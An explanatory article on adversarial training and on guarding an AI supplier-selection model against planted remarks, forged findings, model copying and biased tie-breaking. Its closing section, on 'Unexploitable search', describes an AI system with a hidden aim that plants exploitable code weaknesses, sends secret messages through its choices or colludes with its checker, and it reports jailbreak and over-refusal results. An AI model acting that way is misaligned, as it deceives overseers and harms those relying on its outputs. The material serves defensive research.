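Ilyas and colleagues found evidence of such features in photographs. They changed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would mistake it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. In a second version, each true class always got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on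 the visible content would misclassify ordinary images. The network trained on that version still got 43.7% right, while guessing among the ten classes would have given 10%. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

Adversarial training discourages a model from using such features, which can reduce its accuracy on ordinary cases. That loss may be worth accepting if outsiders can easily change the features, but a company whose comments come only from its own staff might prefer to keep the accuracy.

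Later work disputes how much this theory explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as ordinary ones, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from those that use "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. Retraining the model may remove a bug, though a new one may take its place, while a fragile feature is likely to come back as long as it helps predict the answers in the training data.

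### Searching beyond small changes

B's agent can make large edits. In unrestricted adversarial training, the search may produce any realistic input, so the original label may no longer apply and someone has to judge every new input.

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried adversarial training in 2022 on a classifier that detected whether a passage of fiction described an injury. People looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added those passages to the training data. A rewriting tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements. The finished classifier missed almost no injuries in ordinary text, but a person using the tool could still find a failure in 26 minutes on average, up from 13 before adversarial training. The researchers had hoped for a much larger increase.

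Some failures are hard to train on because nobody can produce the input that triggers them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that develops a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a certain very large number. Nobody knows the factors, so nobody can put them in a training example, but the model could easily check them if someone published them later. Anyone without a particular auditor's key would have the same problem with a supplier model that always chose B when the file contained that auditor's valid digital signature.

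Relaxed adversarial training is an untested research proposal in which the search only has to describe an input that might make the model behave unacceptably. An overseer, either another model or a person with software tools, estimates how likely such an input is to occur and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. Training penalizes the model according to both estimates. The overseer must therefore predict the model's behaviour without running it on the input. According to the essay, this is likely to depend heavily on tools for examining the model's internals.

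Irpan and colleagues describe latent adversarial training as adversarial training on changes to internal activations. It searches for the change to an activation that causes the greatest loss, then trains the later layers to give the right answer anyway. The company could strengthen the "inexperienced company" feature directly, without thinking of all the remarks that might activate it. But the changed activation may not correspond to any possible file, or it may represent a failed audit, in which case keeping the old label would again teach the model to ignore something important.

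| Method | What the search changes | Where the target answer comes from | Access needed, besides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | The input, within a fixed set of changes | The original label | Gradients, or many queries |
| Unrestricted | Any part of the input | A new judgement of each input | Queries; gradients help |
| Relaxed | A description of possible inputs | An overseer's judgement of what is acceptable | Probably the model's internals |
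| Latent | Activations inside the model | The original label | Activations and gradients |
| Consistency training | Nothing; it uses prepared pairs | The model's answer to the clean input | Outputs, or activations for the version that matches them |

All five methods change the model's weights, so a company that rents a model can use them only if the provider allows some form of training. All five also require human judgement, since even in consistency training a person has to decide which changes the model should ignore.

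### Results for language models

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 study by FAR.AI, tested adversarial training on language models with 7 million to 1 billion parameters. The models performed simple classification tasks, such as detecting spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. Each attack added ten tokens to the end of the text, which was unlikely to change the right answer because a spam email with nonsense at the end is still spam. Training started with 2,000 clean examples, and each round added 200 attacked ones.

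Larger models were only slightly more robust without adversarial training, and chance differences between training runs often mattered more than size. During adversarial training, larger models gained robustness faster than smaller ones and reached a higher level. On film reviews, the models were trained against a 10-step search and tested against a 30-step one. After ten rounds, the stronger attack succeeded about half the time on the smaller models and less than 20% of the time on the larger ones. Larger models also take more compute to train per round, so the comparison doesn't show that they would be more robust with the same total compute.

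Larger models that had trained on random tokens also resisted a different attack, which used the gradient to choose tokens, but smaller models showed little of this resistance. The study suggests that the larger models may have learned to ignore the last ten tokens whenever they look suspicious. That would explain the result, but it wouldn't protect them against a well-written remark in the middle of a supplier file.

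Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy test is closer to the supplier case, because the misleading text is an ordinary sentence. They trained models on multiple-choice questions in which a user stated a preference for a wrong option, then tested them on a different set of questions. Both versions of consistency training made the models less likely to choose the user's option, and neither reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. In the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, activation training raised the share of answers that resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 64%. Patching in the clean prompt's activations, which simulates perfect training, raised it to 86%, so the training achieved less than half of the possible gain.

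The drawback is clearer in the jailbreak results. On one set of harmful requests, output training reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. The table gives averages over two test sets for each measure.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
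| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Some of the refusals of harmless requests came from how the researchers selected the final models, and other settings led to fewer refusals but somewhat less safety. The harmless requests were also chosen to look suspicious, so the figures don't measure the refusal rate in everyday use. The test averages combine jailbreak types used in training with types that weren't, so they don't show how much of the protection carries over to new attacks.

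Both tasks had an answer that the researchers considered right, so the results are weak evidence about close calls. They also don't show how much training would reduce the flip rates that Xu and colleagues measured with repeated search, because consistency training used prepared prompts instead of searching for new ones against the latest version of the model.

### Has the crux gone or moved?

A simple model gives some reason to expect that training can remove a crux. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied models that add up weighted features, as the supplier model does, and an attacker who can change every feature by up to ε. For a feature with weight w, their result says that the average change in the weight's size during one training step is at most

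$$g\,\big[\,a\,\mathrm{sgn}(w) - \varepsilon\,\big]$$

where g is a factor that isn't negative and a measures how strongly the feature goes with the right answer. If a is smaller than ε, the weight shrinks towards zero on average. The result assumes that the features are independent of one another once the right answer is known. In experiments, adversarially trained image networks also relied on fewer input features, with little loss of accuracy.

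The same formula does not account for whether a feature ought to matter. If failed audits are so rare in the training data that the audit finding is only weakly correlated with the right choice, training against large changes could remove the model's weight on the audit finding as well as its weight on the founding year.

In larger models, the output can stop depending on a cue while the internal activations still respond to it. Irpan and colleagues found that during output training, the activations for prompts with and without the user's opinion moved further apart, even as the answers became more alike. The model had apparently learned to compensate for the opinion rather than ignore it from the start. Another input might activate the same internal feature without triggering the compensation, though they didn't test this.

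In a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai argues that adversarial training treats symptoms by making a model rely less on certain features. The essay is more hopeful, and describes experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who adversarially trained image classifiers and then looked for changes to images that would still cause errors. Those changes also altered what people saw, while random changes of the same size did not. At least for images, then, adversarial training can bring the features a model depends on closer to the ones people use.

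The company has to search again to find out what happened in a particular model. If the old founding-year attack no longer flips the supplier decision, two further tests on files the model hasn't seen would help explain why. One adds a true but irrelevant remark that A has just moved out of its first office, which, like the founding year, might suggest inexperience. The other reverses the audit result in files where a failed audit should make B win.

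| Founding-year sentence | Remark about A's first office | Failed audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | No flip | Flip | Training removed this dependence |
| No flip | Flip | Flip | The model ignores the date but still responds to signs of inexperience |
| No flip | No flip | No flip | The model may have learned to ignore too much |

The company should record changes in the margin as well as flips, since a wider margin can hide a remaining crux. It should also run the full search for new cruxes, starting from the trained model and using as many attempts as before, because the model may now depend on something nobody thought to test. Replaying the old remarks would show only that the model has learned to resist those remarks, and B's agent could write new ones.

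## Protecting close calls

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't correct close-call flips, but the company can change how it uses the model's answers. A reviewer would first check the facts, then flag the decisions that need a closer look, settle the ties that remain, and later look for patterns across many decisions.

### Checking the decisive facts

B's agent may have forged a document, so the reviewer should confirm each decisive fact with a source that neither supplier controls. For the audit, the reviewer should ask the audit firm rather than rely on the copy of the certificate in the file. Two documents from B's agent count as one source.

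The decisive facts depend on who won. In the original case A wins, and its lower cost and clean audit together guarantee that result, so the reviewer confirms those two. Suppose B's agent had instead swapped the certificate for a forged report of a failed audit. The score would be −0.2 and B would win. The late delivery and failed audit would together guarantee that result, so the reviewer would check those two and discover the forgery.

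The same method catches anyone who flips the decision by falsifying listed findings. Correcting all the false findings would flip the decision back, so the false findings must include a contrastive set. As explained earlier, a set that fixes the decision (a fixing set) shares at least one finding with every contrastive set. A reviewer who checks every finding in a fixing set will therefore check at least one false finding.

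This doesn't catch true but irrelevant remarks, such as the sentence about A's founding year. To find those, the reviewer can run the model again on a file with only the confirmed findings and no outsider's comments. If the winner changes, the comments decided the contract, and the reviewer should check whether any of them was a valid tip.

### Choosing which decisions to review

A company with thousands of files can't check them all this closely, so it might send only decisions with small margins to a person. This makes an attack harder. In the earlier example of random remarks, A was ahead by 0.1 and B's agent needed about three tries to flip the decision. If a person reviews every decision with a margin below 0.3, the agent has to push the score down to −0.3 to win without review, which takes about 44 tries on average.

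But a large margin doesn't prove that a decision is safe. The search by Xu and colleagues flipped many confident decisions and left the model confident in the wrong answer. A model can also show a large margin when the choice should be close. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to pick one of two options with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. It picked the first in all 200 calls. When they told it to split its answers evenly between two options, it again gave the same one every time. Across their tests, the gap between the top two scores ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 on a logarithmic scale, where a gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one.

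Rerunning the file may not reveal the tie either. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), six models played a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. In one version, neither of the two actions was better than the other. When the models reasoned before answering as the matching player, each chose the action listed first in at least 96% of its replies, and Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440. Ten reruns of a supplier file could all give the same answer for the same reason, so the company should also run each file with the suppliers in the opposite order and review any decision that flips.

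Some confident flips will pass these checks too. Reviewing a random 5% of all decisions, whatever their margins, gives the company a chance to find them. If B's agent has flipped 50 decisions, there is a 92% chance that the sample will include at least one of them, though the reviewer still has to recognize what happened.

### Settling ties

If the reviewer still finds both suppliers acceptable, the company needs a tie-breaker that it chose before the bids arrived. A rule such as "the lower estimated cost wins" is easy to check, but B's agent would know exactly which figure to influence. A random draw gives each supplier an even chance, and no remark in the file can change those odds.

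The company shouldn't ask the model to make the draw. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time, and when they asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that when two models claimed to be choosing at random, between 65% and 98% of their answers, depending on the dataset, favoured a particular target. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that using larger or more advanced models doesn't solve the problem. Computing the draw from a string the model was asked to write at random doesn't solve it either, because every model tested in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) used some characters too often.

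A random number from outside the model works much better. Foster told models to choose an option with a stated probability, and without help their choice rates missed the target by 15 to 19 percentage points on average. With a random-number tool, the average miss was 1 to 3 points, about what chance alone would produce. In the matching game, however, the tool was optional. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the two actions were equivalent, but in only 7% when one action offered a larger prize. The company should therefore make the draw itself and treat the result as final.

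The source of the number also matters. A public lottery held after bidding closes would work, as long as the company has announced which numbers favour which supplier. If the company computed the number from the text of the file, B's agent could keep rewording a comment until B won.

An adversary can still gain by creating ties. Suppose supplier A is worth 100, supplier B is worth 95, and the company draws at random between suppliers within 3 of each other. If B's agent inflates B's estimated value to 97, B gets a 50% chance at a contract it should have lost. If the higher estimate always won, the agent would have to inflate B's value past 100. The draw lets a smaller lie win the contract, but only half the time.

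The company could set B's chance at 50% when the suppliers are tied and lower it steadily to zero as A's lead grows to 3. An estimate of 97 would then gain B nothing, and one of 98.5 would give it a 25% chance. But even a tiny exaggeration would help a little when the suppliers are within 3 of each other. B's owner might also enter a second supplier with a nearly identical bid, which would raise the owner's chance in a three-way draw to two thirds. The company can prevent this by drawing between owners instead of bids.

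### Looking for one-sided outcomes

Suppose 200 close calls should split evenly between A and B, but 130 go to B. If each has a probability p of going to B, the number of wins in n decisions has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), so the excess in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}} = \frac{30}{7.07} \approx 4.2$$

A fair coin would give B at least 130 wins about once in 75,000 attempts.

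The calculation assumes the decisions are independent. If the 200 files were 20 batches of ten near-identical files, and the model always gave a whole batch to the same supplier, the standard deviation would be 22.4 instead of 7.07. The excess would be only 1.3 standard deviations, and a fair process would produce a result at least that favourable to B about 13% of the time. For the same reason, extra runs on the same file don't count as extra decisions.

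The test also needs the right baseline. If the model picks the first-listed supplier in every tie and B comes first in 60% of files, B's expected number of wins is 120, and 130 is only 1.4 standard deviations above that. The company would still have a biased process, but no evidence of an adversary. B may also deserve more than half of the contracts if it is usually the slightly better supplier. Once the company settles ties by a draw, B should win about half of them, but those outcomes test only the draw. To test the model, the company should record which supplier the model picked before each draw.

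Someone also has to decide which files are close calls without knowing who won. If the company defined them by the model's margin, a remark that pushed a file far towards B would remove that file from the test.

A high z shows that the assumed process explains the results poorly. It doesn't identify the cause, prove that anyone intended it or show which of the 130 decisions would otherwise have gone to A. An even split doesn't prove that the process is neutral. In Foster's experiment, Gemma 4's perfectly predictable choices averaged out to 50% because each action came first in half of the prompts. Similarly, B might win 80 of the 100 files in which its agent left a comment and 20 of the other 100, for an even total of 100 out of 200. The company should therefore compare groups of files as well as the total. If it compares 20 groups and flags any result with a probability below 5%, it should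 expect about one false alarm.

A patient adversary can stay below the detection threshold. If B wins 110 of 200 close calls, or 55%, it gains ten contracts over an even split, but that result is only 1.4 standard deviations above even. Foster collected 1,440 answers per condition from each open-weight model to have about an 88% chance of detecting a five-point bias, after allowing for multiple tests.

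### Averaging many rollouts

Running the model many times and averaging its scores makes random flips less likely. Suppose A leads by 0.4 on average, but its lead varies randomly between rollouts with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging n independent rollouts reduces that standard deviation to 1/√n. But a remark that lowers A's lead by 0.5 in every rollout also lowers the average by 0.5, however many rollouts there are.

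| Rollouts averaged | B wins without the remark | B wins with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 54% |
| 25 | 2% | 69% |
| 400 | almost never | 98% |

If the remark stays in the file, averaging across runs makes B's win more reliable. Averaging helps only if the runs differ in whatever causes the shift. Putting A first in half of the runs and B first in the other half can cancel a preference for the first position, and leaving out the outsider's comments removes their effect. Separate runs may also vary too little for averaging to matter. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same survey question 50 times as the same fictional person, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases.

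### Publishing or withholding cruxes

The cruxes could be useful to the people affected by a decision as well as to the company's reviewers. If the company tells A that it lost because of a failed audit, A can produce the certificate to correct the error, or pass the next audit.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, call the ability to change a model's decision by altering things one can change "recourse". For a person with features x who received an unfavourable decision from a classifier f, they look for the cheapest change a that would reverse it:

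$$\min_a\; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a) = \text{favourable},\;\; a \in A(x)$$

Here A(x) contains only the changes open to that person, so it could include paying off a debt but not getting younger. In the paper's experiments, a solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the best answer or prove that none exists. A list of changes that would flip the decision is called a flipset. In the paper's hypothetical example, a person who was refused a loan could get it by cutting debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account. American law already requires lenders to explain the principal reason for a refusal, but that reason may be something the applicant can't change. If supplier A lost because of its founding year, knowing that wouldn't help it win next time, though it might help it complain about the decision.

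Publishing cruxes also helps people who want to change the model's decision without improving anything. Ustun and colleagues describe strategic classification as the study of classifiers that resist such manipulation. The same crux can lead to improvement or manipulation. For example, A might respond to a failed audit by fixing its factory or by hiring a more lenient auditor. Relying on features that nobody can change makes gaming harder, but Ustun and colleagues point out that it can also deny people recourse. The company would do better to rely on features that suppliers can change only by becoming better suppliers, and to verify them.

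Explanations can also help an outsider copy the model. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2024) describes an attack that queries a model, receives each decision with a LIME or SHAP explanation, uses the explanation to choose informative new queries, and trains a copy on the answers. The attack needed significantly fewer queries than earlier ones to make comparably accurate copies. The paper tests it on simple models such as decision trees and logistic regression, so the results may not carry over to large language models. B's agent could use a copy to try out remarks or forged findings without the company noticing.

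Withholding the explanation achieves little for very simple models. The supplier model has four unknown numbers (a starting score and three weights). Anyone who can submit four suitable files and see the exact probabilities can convert those probabilities into scores and solve for all four numbers. Returning only the winner, without probabilities, would hide more.

The case for disclosing a crux is strongest when it is legitimate, the company can verify it, and the supplier learns about it after the decision. The company should tell A that its audit counted against it, without telling B's agent which remarks made the model doubt A. It should keep spurious cruxes within the review team while it removes them, since publishing them mostly helps people exploit them. However, outsiders can't complain about a spurious crux that the company has hidden and failed to fix. An independent auditor with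 access to the full list of cruxes would reduce that risk.

### Unexploitable search

The adversary could also be the AI system itself. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) considers a system that gives good answers but chooses among them to serve a hidden aim. It might write working code with a subtle weakness that it can exploit later. It could also use its choices to send a secret message, since 100 free choices between A and B can carry 100 bits. The paper is part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) research programme, as is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). In debate, a second AI system points out flaws in the first one's answers, but the first may still be able to misuse a choice between answers that both pass.

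Pfau and Irving propose training the system in a game between two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without seeing the test.
3. If the output passes, Alice wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that passes and scores about as well on the task.

If Alice picks supplier B in every close call, Bob can win every time by labelling B evil and offering A instead. Picking each supplier half the time limits him to winning half the time. When there are more than two equally good outputs, Bob does best to let only one pass, chosen at random, and Alice can do no better than to pick each equally often, which leaves her no freedom to serve a hidden aim.

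In a choice between two suppliers, an outside random draw achieves the same thing more simply. The game is meant for tasks such as programming or research advice, where nobody can list all the good answers and draw one. Pfau and Irving consider two simpler methods and reject both. Rewarding variety might only make the system vary the names in its code. Accepting only answers that a random k-bit hash maps to zero would take about 2ᵏ attempts, and k might need to be in the thousands.

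The proposal depends on strong assumptions. Even to reach its modest initial goal, that at most half of the outputs are bad, Pfau and Irving assume that every bad output has a good one near it that scores about as well, such as the same program without the weakness. They don't define "near", and the assumption has to mean roughly one good output for each bad one. If a thousand bad programs shared a single good neighbour, choosing evenly among them would still almost always produce a bad program. The result also assumes that the players have unlimited computing power. To make the game practical, Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can define, which works only if short prompts can distinguish every kind of bad output. Alice and Bob must also not share a hidden aim, or they could cooperate.

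One commenter on the proposal objected that the game could make a harmless system worse. If Alice always behaved well, Bob could label good behaviour evil, and she would have to behave badly half the time to keep him guessing. The reply was that most of Bob's useful tests would concern harmless differences, and that a hidden aim is hard for Alice to achieve if she can't pursue it consistently across many tasks. Even so, according to the reply, the game probably wouldn't prevent every instance of something as serious as a hidden weakness in code. The commenter preferred to penalize the system for departing from what a person would have done next. That approach requires samples of human work and could hold a very capable system back.

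It is not known whether the game works in practice. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists questions with no known earlier work, including a simple benchmark for the problem and a protocol for testing solutions against an opposing team.
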